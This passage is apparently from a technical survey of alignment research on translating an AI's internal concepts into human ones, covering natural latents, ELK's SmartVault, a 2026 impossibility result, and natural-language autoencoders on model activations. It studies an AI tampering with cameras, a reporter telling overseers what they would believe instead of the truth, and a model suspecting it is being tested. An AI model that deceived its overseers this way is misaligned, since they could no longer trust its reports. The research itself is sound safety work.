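The AI can't rely on people's judgements alone. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks which world is best. One world contains a genocide that hardly any of the pictures show. The AI may learn only that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. It could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions, but people can't foresee everything an action will do, and a premodern thinker's picture of the world might have had no place for genetic engineering. Observing people's behaviour isn't enough either, because many people care about strangers whom none of their choices affect, and those choices can't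 reveal how much they care.

Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out what it means for hidden variables in a person's model to correspond to something in the world or in another model, and which functions of which variables they correspond to. An AI might predict badly if it adopted the person's model, but if it kept its own, it might find nothing there that the person's values apply to. Wentworth expects some variables to have counterparts in other models. For example, examining one tree tells you something about other trees, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that pattern.

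### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* when such a counterpart must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain these observations with different hidden variables, or latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. For example, in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

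The theorem uses two conditions on a hidden variable $\Lambda$:

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, the two parts are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either part alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Measuring any small region gives almost the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in a distant one.

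Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and that both of their variables mediate. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

Given any value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, because Bob's variable mediates between them. So $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are always equal, since both are Alice's variable, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they don't vary. Redundancy is therefore enough to ensure that Alice's variable has just one value for each value of Bob's.

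Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable. Each mediates trivially, since nothing about it remains uncertain once Bob knows it. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it on their own.

Suppose that on some nights there is knocking in the walls of both the bedroom and the kitchen. Alice thinks a ghost is visiting and Bob thinks the heating pipes are expanding, but they make the same predictions. Listening in either room is enough to tell whether it is a knocking night. On those nights, the exact times of the knocks in one room are unrelated to the times in the other. By the theorem, whether a ghost is visiting is a function of Bob's variable, so Bob can translate "a ghost is visiting" as "the pipes are expanding". But Alice cares about whether the ghost is happy, and the knocks give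 no evidence about that, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ghost's happiness has a counterpart in Bob's model.

If Alice can inspect Bob's model, she can also work out the function from his variable to hers. For each value of his variable, she checks what he would expect to observe and uses that to find the corresponding value of her own. De Blanc's method could not use observations this way in the valve example, because the only sensor reading never changed.

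### A coin in two batches

Suppose Alice flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Beforehand, she considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. If the coin is close to fair, Alice can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from either batch alone.

But no finite batch fixes the bias exactly, so redundancy can hold only for the bias to a "reasonable precision", as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* puts it. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by conditional entropy, $H(\Lambda \mid X)$, the average number of bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remain for someone who knows $X$. An unseen toss of a fair coin has one bit. They prove that if Bob's variable mediates to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and each part determines Alice's to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$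 bits, then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

They apply this to a very coarse summary of the coin, namely whether the first batch has more heads or more tails. The first batch determines this completely, while the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up 6 per cent of the possibilities and leave up to one bit each. If Bob's hidden variable is the bias, the bound is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

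For a finer summary, Alice could round the bias to the nearest tenth. The rounded bias has about 3.4 bits of entropy, and either batch leaves about 0.33 bits of it undetermined, so Bob's variable must leave at most about 0.65 bits undetermined. But rounding weakens mediation. Among coins that round to 0.5, a first batch with 545 heads still makes it likely that the second will have more than 500. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and they still share about 0.9 bits given the rounded bias. Coarser rounding makes the variable easier to recover from each batch but leaves more of the information they share unexplained.

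### Where the guarantee stops

Many things people value don't satisfy redundancy. Wentworth mentions a smile that is really a rictus grin. What the person feels may leave no trace in two separate places, or in any place that somebody will look. An AI's model may still contain a variable for that feeling, but the theorem implies that Alice can't count on every model Bob might have to contain one.

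Approximation is a more serious problem for an AI that plans. If a translation fails completely in one case out of 1,000, and nobody can tell which, the average uncertainty is only about 0.01 bits. That is harmless if the cases arise at random, but a planner looking for high-scoring outcomes may seek out the cases where the translation is wrong. The size of the error also depends on how Alice divides up the world. Wentworth and Lorell's bound gets worse as the number of parts increases, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate parts.

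The agents must also make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, although they may disagree about everything else. This assumption is reasonable for two scientific theories in an area where both work well, such as Newton's and Einstein's accounts of slow-moving objects. It doesn't hold for de Blanc's four-cell and five-cell corridors. It may also fail for a powerful AI, since people would often use one because it predicts things they can't.

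Wentworth and Lorell's earlier definition allowed a natural latent to contain random noise. Noisy latents are easier to find in data but give weaker guarantees. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that whenever a noisy latent exists, so does a noise-free one of comparable accuracy. That proof had an invalid step, and the result was settled only by a new proof in August 2026. Examples are still scarce, and *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, criticizes the "hand-waving" that connects the existing ones to the mathematics.

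Wentworth and Lorell also have evidence from outside mathematics. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might mean. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. This suggests that different minds often arrive at the same concepts, but a designer still has to work out which of an AI's concepts is the right one.

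### The guarded diamond

Engineers could instead train a system to translate. Christiano and colleagues study how to train an AI to report what it knows, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Their main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's many devices by choosing plans whose predicted camera footage looks good. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

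The predictor presumably represents the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't predict the faked video. So the designers add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

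Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's location in that record and gives the matching answer. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

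| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters are always right. If people sometimes mislabel the data, the human simulator fits better, because it copies their mistakes.

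*Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search for any mapping between the two models could end up with the human simulator, because the simulator also translates the observations correctly. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters that respond to what is really happening. For example, two worlds could produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, but the direct translator can give different answers. A reporter could still earn this reward by responding to an irrelevant difference, such as the amount of dust in the room.

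Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't rule out the human simulator either, because it assumes that the two models make the same predictions. A person who believes the faked video expects to find the diamond when they open the vault, but the predictor expects an empty pedestal. The theorem therefore doesn't apply in the cases where the designers most need a translation.

### Honest answers and approved answers

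In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this difficulty. They define an honest answer as the one most probable according to the agent's own model. Honest answers can be false, but a sufficiently capable agent with enough information will be honest exactly when it is right, which might suggest that rewarding true answers is enough.

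Training an AI on an evaluator's feedback isn't enough to make it answer honestly if the evaluator is fallible. Suppose an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer makes mistakes in a pattern the AI can learn, every agent that performs optimally on this feedback predicts the engineer's verdicts instead of answering honestly. If all the training labels are correct but the engineer would miss subtler bugs elsewhere, both kinds of agent do equally well in training. A method that selects agents only by their performance in training may then produce either one, so it can't guarantee the honest one.

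This shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, not that honest agents are unlikely. It also doesn't rule out methods that inspect an agent's internal computations. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so they don't address ontology identification. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question referred to a variable that the agent's model doesn't have.

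*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to elicit more of a language model's knowledge by varying the quality of oversight during training. The model learns how answers should differ between weaker and stronger evaluators, and in use it must answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. But developers can train it only with evaluators they can provide, so it might extrapolate to an evaluator slightly more careful than the best of them, who could still be fooled by a good enough fake.

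### Would a solution prove too much?

A 2022 response to Christiano and colleagues raised the question of how an algorithm could extend our concepts without knowing our values. Its central argument concerns an automated ontology identifier, a method that takes a predictor and some questions people can answer reliably, and produces a reporter. For the SmartVault, the easy cases might be plans that use only one device. The reporter must never classify the diamond as safe when it isn't, and must correctly classify it as safe in at least one case outside the easy set.

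These modest requirements have a surprising consequence. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, 400 of them keep the diamond safe, and people can recognize 100 of those. The identifier's reporter finds at least one more. Since its "yes" answers are always right, the designers can add them to the training data, train a new predictor and repeat the process. After at most 300 rounds, the reporters together say "yes" to all 400 safe plans and "no" to everything else. (With infinitely many plans, the argument doesn't show that the process ever gets this far.)

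A few answers to simple questions would then settle every question of this kind, including those that require people to decide what their words should mean. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because it couldn't use any food on Earth. But a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To handle both cases, the reporter would need to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds, and the training data contained nothing about that. This argument is not a formal proof of impossibility.

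One reply is that the surprising result comes from assuming that the designers can always find a predictor whose internal computations settle at least one more case. If some cases are ambiguous, there was never much reason to believe this. Christiano and colleagues set ambiguous cases aside and ask only about those with a clear answer. Another reply is that a reporter can answer "ambiguous". A planner could then avoid plans that grind the diamond to dust and choose one that clearly keeps it safe.

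The defence is that knowing when to say "ambiguous" also requires knowing our values. Rotating a dog is harmless and reflecting it is fatal, although both are simple geometric operations. Someone who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules couldn't have taught the reporter to treat the two operations differently.

The replies seem right about the SmartVault, where many plans have a clear outcome that people can't check. They help less with the dog, because "Is the dog healthy?" looks like a clear question to anyone who doesn't know about the molecules.

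### Translating a language model's activations into English

Researchers have begun to train translators for real systems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work with activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it reads and writes. They train two copies of the model together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a short English text, and the reconstructor uses only that text to produce an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation. They score the pair by the fraction of variance explained,

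$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The copies first practise on summaries of the text the model was reading, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the text. They reconstructed one activation from the original text and one from the edited text, then shifted the model's own activation in the direction of the difference between the two. With a strong enough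 shift, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time.

The translations have also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

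However, the texts often contain false details. For example, when the model is reading about a dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring words. They can check claims about the passage against the passage itself, but they have no independent record of the model's beliefs against which to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. They can only check that such claims become rarer when they make the test more realistic.

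Unlike the SmartVault's reporter, the verbalizer isn't rewarded for answers that people believe, so its training doesn't favour the human simulator in the same way. But the verbalizer shares the weakness of de Blanc's two maps. If it consistently swapped the words "safe" and "stolen", the reconstructor could learn to reverse the swap, and the score would be just as good. Practice on ordinary summaries and a penalty for drifting too far during later training help the words keep their usual meanings.

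*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests methods that split a model's activations into separate features, using concepts known in advance. Each feature usually responds to only one concept, but changing that feature often affects many others. A feature that accurately indicates whether the diamond is present could therefore still be an unsafe target for a planner, because adjusting it might also change what the model represents about the camera.

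## Paperclips and gliders: utility functions that apply to every computable universe

De Blanc's maps and the SmartVault's reporter are both meant to match things in one model of the world to the same things in another. Two proposals for Dai's framework are meant to avoid specifying any physics. They define the goal on strings of bits, which a program for any computable universe can print, and rely on the universal prior to connect those strings to the physical world.

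### Making a string more probable

Slepnev's *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) starts from a difficulty with Dai's list of programs. Nobody knows the true physics of our world, and it seems hard to find people, or even paperclips, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics program. But the universal prior gives a probability to every finite string of bits, so a designer could choose a string that describes the shape of a paperclip, type it into a computer, and ask a UDT agent to make that string as probable as possible.

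The probability of the paperclip string $A$, written $P(A)$, is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with $A$. The definition of the universal prior fixes this number, just as the definition of π fixes π, but the number still depends on what the agent outputs. This is because some programs simulate our universe, including the computer that runs the agent, and then print what they find at some place in it. Suppose our universe takes 500 bits to specify, and another 300 bits specify where to look and how to turn what is there into a string. If the agent's output leads to a paperclip in that place, this 800-bit program prints $A$ and adds $2^{-800}$ to $P(A)$. Otherwise it prints something else and adds nothing.

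The agent is in the same position here as in Newcomb's problem, where the world program has no inputs. *Controlling Constant Programs* explains that an agent's decision makes statements about that decision true or false, and that the agent can then infer what follows from them. Since the universal prior is a mixture of all programs, some of those consequences concern $P(A)$.

The agent's influence on $P(A)$ is extremely small. If $A$ is 250 bits long, a program of perhaps 260 bits can contain $A$ and print it, which contributes far more to $P(A)$ than any simulation of our universe. But the agent can't change that contribution, so it cancels out when the agent compares its options, like the constant utility that the diamond maximiser assigned to universes made of quarks.

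*Ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy*, a reply to Slepnev, describes an agent that controls Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. If a 1,000-bit program runs the agent and halts only when the agent returns 1, the agent's choice changes the constant by $2^{-1000}$. The constant contains enough information to determine which programs halt. The reply's author found it confusing that an agent could apparently also control the answers to questions that even a halting oracle can't settle. According to a comment on the reply, Christiano saw nothing to worry about, since such agents control mathematical facts all the time.

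No program can compute the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises this as an objection to a related argument, since beings inside a program couldn't use the prior or simulate anyone who did. Slepnev's agent only has to estimate how its choice changes what certain programs print, which it can do without knowing $P(A)$. But its mathematical intuition subroutine would have to get differences of around $2^{-800}$ roughly right.

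### What the agent would build

Slepnev suggests giving the agent some means of acting, such as an internet connection. He expects it to find our universe among the programs, notice itself there, and "pave over our world" so that it looks like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. A point of view is a way of reading a string out of the physical world, and $P(A)$ goes up with every program that reads out $A$. Slepnev thinks the agent would be as willing as AIXI to kill everyone. Unlike AIXI, it probably wouldn't destroy itself by mining its own processor for silicon, since it knows the processor is part of the world it is trying to influence.

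Some readers doubted that programs could easily read strings out of physics. One pointed out that the quantum state of a memory chip looks nothing like the string stored on it. Another replied that a fairly short program could convert one into the other. A sceptic thought it might take more data to find and interpret the memory than to specify both the universe and the memory's contents. The sceptic suggested running a ready-made computer pattern for a while in Golly, a simulator for Conway's Game of Life, and then trying to extract the contents of the computer's memory with a hex editor, which displays raw data. The person who had proposed the short program then conceded that the claim had assumed a universe containing only the memory.

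If the sceptic's guess is right, finding the string in the example above would take more than 500 + 250 = 750 bits. This isn't absurd, because singling out one cubic centimetre of the observable universe takes about 290 bits, unless the place has some shorter description. Needing many bits wouldn't remove the agent's control, since the agent can influence only the programs that contain it, however little weight they have, but it would affect what the agent builds.

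Suppose a program needs 700 bits to find and decode a string on a hard drive, and 800 bits to recognise a piece of bent wire and describe it in the designer's format. A stored copy of $A$ then adds $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as much to $P(A)$ as a paperclip does. The agent would fill the world with hard drives and might never make a paperclip, because the goal refers only to the string, which the designer's computer already holds.

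Places with short descriptions also count for more. A copy of $A$ at a place with a 60-bit address adds as much as 1,024 copies at different places with 70-bit addresses. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many programs contain agents with a motive to influence the universal prior, because others may be using it to make predictions. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how a civilisation might do this. The civilisation would choose outputs it could easily influence, considering what other civilisations were likely to target, and build complex machinery to control those outputs precisely. Slepnev's agent would have reason to do the same, so it might put much of its effort into a few easily described places.

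### Balancing paperclips and staples

Slepnev also suggests asking the agent to balance paperclips and staples. If $B$ is a string that describes a staple, the agent should minimise $|P(A) - P(B)|$.

Maximising $P(A)$ fits the split form of Dai's utility function, in which each program has its own weight and utility. Here a program's utility is 1 if it prints $A$ and 0 if it doesn't. The balance doesn't fit this form. Suppose two universes have the same weight $w$, and each will print either $A$ or $B$. If one prints $A$ and the other $B$, they balance exactly. If both print the same string, they add $2w$ to the difference. So what the agent wants in one universe depends on what happens in the other, and someone who could see only one universe might not recognise the agent as maximising anything. Slepnev describes the agent as choosing between several possible universal priors, rather than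 treating the prior as a fixed distribution over universes.

A designer who asked for this balance would probably get only paperclips or only staples. Suppose the shortest program that prints $A$ has 260 bits and the shortest one that prints $B$ has 261. These two programs alone make $P(A)$ larger than $P(B)$ by $2^{-261}$. If our universe takes 500 bits to specify, the programs that begin by simulating it have a total weight of at most $2^{-500}$. The agent can't eliminate the difference, so it does best by making only staples. It would make both only if the two strings were almost equally probable to begin with.

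Slepnev called the idea scary because well-meaning people might use it. They could work out which descriptions of a human brain correspond to happiness and ask an AI to make those descriptions more probable. He thought this might work, and might even be better than an AI built with no regard for human values. But he thought we would still lose much of what we care about.

### An agent that wants gliders

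*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2015, posted under the name Squark) keeps more of a goal's structure than a single string can. Its example uses Conway's Game of Life, a universe of square cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive and dies otherwise. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted diagonally by one cell.

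Kosoy first imagines an agent that lives in such a universe and wants gliders. It can influence only part of the grid, because effects spread by at most one cell per step. Starting from a single cell, this region contains 9 cells after one step and 25 after two. Let $h$ be a history of the region, $n(h,t)$ the number of gliders in it at step $t$, and $\beta$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Her description of the agent's utility amounts to

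$$U(h) = \sum_t \beta^t\, n(h,t).$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a glider that exists from step 10 onwards is worth 3.5 in total, and one that exists from step 20 onwards is worth 1.2.

Kosoy then wants to release the agent from the Game of Life, so that it looks for the game wherever it occurs and makes gliders there. She treats a universe as an infinite string of bits and fixes an encoding $f$ that matches every possible history of the region with exactly one string. For example, $f$ could list the cells step by step, writing 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. The first 1 + 9 + 25 = 35 bits would then cover steps 0 to 2. Most strings describe histories that break the rules, so the utility function also has to say what those are worth. The following formula is a reconstruction from Kosoy's verbal definitions and her answers to readers:

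$$U^*(x) = \sum_t \beta^t \big[\, n_W(h,t) - \alpha\, v(h,t) \,\big], \qquad h = f^{-1}(x).$$

Here $n_W$ is the number of gliders in the part of the history that obeys the rules, $v$ is the number of cells that break them, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of $U^*$ under the universal prior, with logical uncertainty about each policy's consequences.

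The original goal doesn't determine $\alpha$, because no cell ever breaks the rules in the agent's home universe. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, making 100 rule-breaking cells follow the rules is worth as much as one glider. If $\alpha$ is 1, making just one cell follow them is worth as much as a glider, even in a completely dead grid. The designers have to choose a value, just as they have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

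The utility function must also be bounded. A 200-bit program can run for far more than $2^{200}$ steps before it stops. If utility could grow without limit, a few short programs with enormous outputs would outweigh all the others, and the expected value would almost always diverge. In the glider example, $\beta^t$ shrinks much faster than the region grows, so the total stays finite.

### Finding the game on a laptop

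A reader asked how the utility function could recognise a Game of Life running on a laptop. Kosoy replied that it doesn't need to, because some programs simulate our universe, extract the laptop's cells, and print them in the format that $f$ takes as input. The extraction should be fairly simple, because the cells have a natural representation in the physical world. The agent's actions affect what such a program prints, so the agent cares about the laptop.

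This addresses the diamond maximiser's indifference to universes made of quarks. Kosoy's agent can learn that its universe runs on quantum physics and still have a goal to pursue, as long as a short program can extract a Game of Life from that universe.

Another reader doubted that this handles the different levels at which people describe the world. Either $f$ has to pick out gliders from physics, in which case defining $f$ is most of the problem, or the universal prior has to supply a description that contains them. But the universal prior might favour descriptions of physics alone, and a game on a real computer might not follow the rules exactly, because a cosmic ray could flip a cell. Kosoy answered that the strings aren't observations to explain and have no fixed relation to any particular description of the universe. Every program contributes, but the agent's choice depends on those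 that print the game in the right format.

Her utility function also handles cosmic rays well. If a cosmic ray flips a cell at step $t$ and the game continues normally from the new state, only that one cell has violated the rules, which lowers the utility by $\alpha\beta^t$.

The same reader preferred to give the agent's hypotheses access to a ready-made simulator of the Game of Life. A hypothesis that used the simulator would be shorter, so designers could find the game in the physical world by looking at how the best hypothesis used it. But a hypothesis could include its own simulator without becoming much longer. The designers could make the supplied simulator faster, or give it information that a hypothesis can't get elsewhere, though the reader thought both fixes had serious flaws.

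Kosoy expects a good description of human preferences to have a similar form. She thinks people have an innate model of reality, inherited or acquired in early childhood, that describes the world mostly in terms of humans, their emotions and their interactions. If this model replaced the Game of Life, the agent would care about anything with a simple decoding into the model's concepts, including biological humans and computer emulations of their brains.

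The rules of the Game of Life fit into three sentences, but nobody can write down the innate human model. The penalty for breaking rules could also give the agent a reason to prefer simulated people to real ones. A simulation can follow the model's rules perfectly, but real people probably don't, because the model is only a rough description of them.

### How much the encoding matters

The agent's behaviour shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of format. Kosoy argues that it hardly does. Suppose $g$ is another encoding, and a program of $K$ bits converts strings from $g$ to $f$. Any program that prints a history in format $g$ then has a counterpart that is about $K$ bits longer and prints it in format $f$. Conversion in the other direction costs about the same. If $\mu_f(H)$ is the prior probability of the strings that encode a set of histories $H$ under $f$, then, up to a constant,

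$$2^{-K}\mu_g(H) \;\le\; \mu_f(H) \;\le\; 2^{K}\mu_g(H).$$

For simple changes of format, the bound may be tight enough. Kosoy compares an encoding in which 1 means alive, one in which 1 means dead, and one in which a cell is alive if the number of 1s up to that point is odd. The string 1101 stands for alive, alive, dead, alive in the first encoding, dead, dead, alive, dead in the second, and alive, dead, dead, alive in the third. If converting between them takes 10 bits, no history's weight changes by more than a factor of 1,024. Kosoy expects the agent's actions to have a very similar effect on the number of gliders in all three cases.

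But for a re-encoding of 100 bits, still a very short program, the factor is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Suppose that under $g$ the agent values gliders on silicon chips a billion times as much as gliders represented by parked railway wagons. Under $f$ it could value the wagon gliders $10^{21}$ times as much as the chip gliders without exceeding the bound. A re-encoding that changed all weights by the same factor would not affect the agent's behaviour, so the problem comes from encodings that favour some histories over others.

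A reader illustrated this objection with an agent that should do something silly whenever it sees a particular input. An $f$ that gives more weight to histories in which the silly action is a good idea is enough to produce this behavior. The agent rarely knows enough about the world to rule such histories out, and $f$ need not take much longer to describe than the action. Kosoy accepted that the weights depend on $f$, but replied that they depend just as much on the choice of universal machine. She added that these differences become negligible for an agent with a lot of evidence.

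Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show why the comparison with universal machines isn't reassuring. Kosoy's reply works for prediction but not for action, because of priors like the one that keeps AIXI in a fixed routine. To build such a prior, Leike and Hutter take an ordinary universal mixture of environments, $\xi$, and any computable policy $\pi$. Then they define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays zero reward forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

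$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same predictions, so their relative weights stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. Departing from $\pi$ can earn reward only if $\xi$ is right, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from it. If $\pi$ predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, the agent can be stuck with a third of the possible reward, although random guessing would earn half.

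This takes very little bias in one direction. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the bad machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. To run the bad machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a description of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, plus some fixed overhead. Designers could insist on machines for which translation takes few extra bits in both directions, but, as Leike and Hutter note, they would still have to choose the reference machine.

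Their theorem is about AIXI, though they say the problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learners generally. UDT may have the same problem. In the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, one worry is that an agent with a broad prior won't learn, because something strange in the prior makes it obey commands from imaginary gods. One participant asks whether this is specific to UDT, since a Bayesian agent might also avoid apples all its life if its prior contained a god who rewards this after death.

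The agent that has to choose between chips and railway wagons can learn everything about both without finding out which of them $f$ should favour, because that is a fact about its goal. Kosoy makes the same point in another reply, calling the choice of universal prior as arbitrary as the choice of utility function. The designers therefore have to choose the encoding and the machine as carefully as the rest of the goal. This leaves open whether a universal prior is the right measure of how much to care about each universe.

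### Connecting a goal to a physical theory

An agent that considered all programs at every decision would make no use of physics. In *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015), Kosoy asks how an agent could instead rely on a theory $T$ learned from observation. The theory has to assign probabilities to whole histories, so it needs both laws of motion and a distribution over starting states, such as one that makes each cell alive or dead at random.

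The obvious shortcut is to calculate expected utility from $T$'s histories and treat all other universes as a constant. This fails because $T$ writes histories in a format that suits the physics, while the utility function expects the format that suits the goal. Kosoy's solution uses the fact that the universal prior already contains every re-encoding. In reconstructed notation, the value of a policy $\pi$ is approximately

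$$C + \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} 2^{-\ell(a)}\; \mathbb{E}_T\big[\,U^*(a(x)) \mid \pi\,\big],$$

where $C$ covers the universes in which $T$ is false, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of programs that convert one format into another, and $\ell(a)$ is the length of program $a$ in bits. The programs in $\mathcal{A}$ must also be quick to run. An agent with limited computing power can be expected to estimate twice a difficult constant at about twice its estimate of the constant itself, because doubling is easy. It can't be expected to know the consequences of a conversion that takes longer than it has.

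Suppose $T$ describes a Game of Life but writes 0 for a live cell and 1 for a dead one, while the goal uses the opposite convention. Without conversion, an empty region looks like a solid mass of live cells that survive when, under the game's rules, they should die of overcrowding. A short program that swaps the digits corrects this and makes the gliders identifiable. Kosoy expects the term for the right conversion to account for most of the difference between policies.

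In this example, whether it does depends on $\alpha$. Suppose the swap takes 8 more bits than reading the string directly. Relative to the direct reading, a glider then earns 1/256, or about 0.004, per step before discounting. In the direct reading, every real live cell looks like a cell that died on schedule, which removes one violation and earns $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the agent cares more about many live cells than about gliders, so it would fill the grid with stationary two-by-two blocks, which fit more live cells into the same space. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001, it would make gliders instead.

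De Blanc's method picks the best map between two models, whereas Kosoy's sum includes every map that is easy to compute and gives the simplest the most weight. In the example where a valve heats either a bedroom or a storeroom, two maps fit perfectly. If they are equally long, the agent is indifferent between the rooms. If one map is one bit shorter, it counts twice as much and the agent acts on it, even though the maps' lengths depend on the choice of machine.

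Kosoy left it to later posts to explain how a physical theory accounts for the agent and the everyday world it experiences. Her later theory, *Infra Bayesian physicalism*, starts from joint beliefs about physics and computations.

### The button that the agent never presses

In the procrastination paradox, an agent can press a button at any step, and its utility is 1 if it ever does and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step loses nothing, because the agent can still press the button later. If it reasons this way at every step, it never presses the button and gets 0.

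Kosoy blames the utility function. Write a history as a string with a 1 at the step when the agent presses the button and 0 everywhere else. Pressing at step 1,000 gives a string that agrees with the all-zero string for a very long time, and pressing at step 1,000,000 gives one that agrees for even longer. The strings approach the all-zero string, but their utility stays at 1 while the utility of the all-zero string is 0. Kosoy therefore requires utility functions to be upper semicontinuous. That means that if a series of histories $x_1, x_2, \dots$ approaches a history $x$, then

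$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} U(x_n) \le U(x).$$

The button's utility function fails this test because 1 is greater than 0. If pressing at step $t$ is worth $0.9^t$, the function passes and the agent should press at once. Every upper semicontinuous function on these strings has a best history, so the agent can't always improve its result by waiting. Kosoy says the condition resolves the paradox in the form Yudkowsky gave it in 2013, but she leaves out the proof.

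The condition still allows goals that rank an infinite life above every finite one. When a reader objected that a bounded utility function undervalues living forever, Kosoy offered one that gives $1 - e^{-T/\tau}$ for $T$ years of life and 2 for an infinite life. The utility of a finite life approaches 1 as $T$ grows, which is less than 2, so the function meets the condition. But the condition rules out the goal of pressing the button eventually, no matter when. Designers have to penalize delay or accept that never pressing the button is at least as good.

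### Why discounting has little effect

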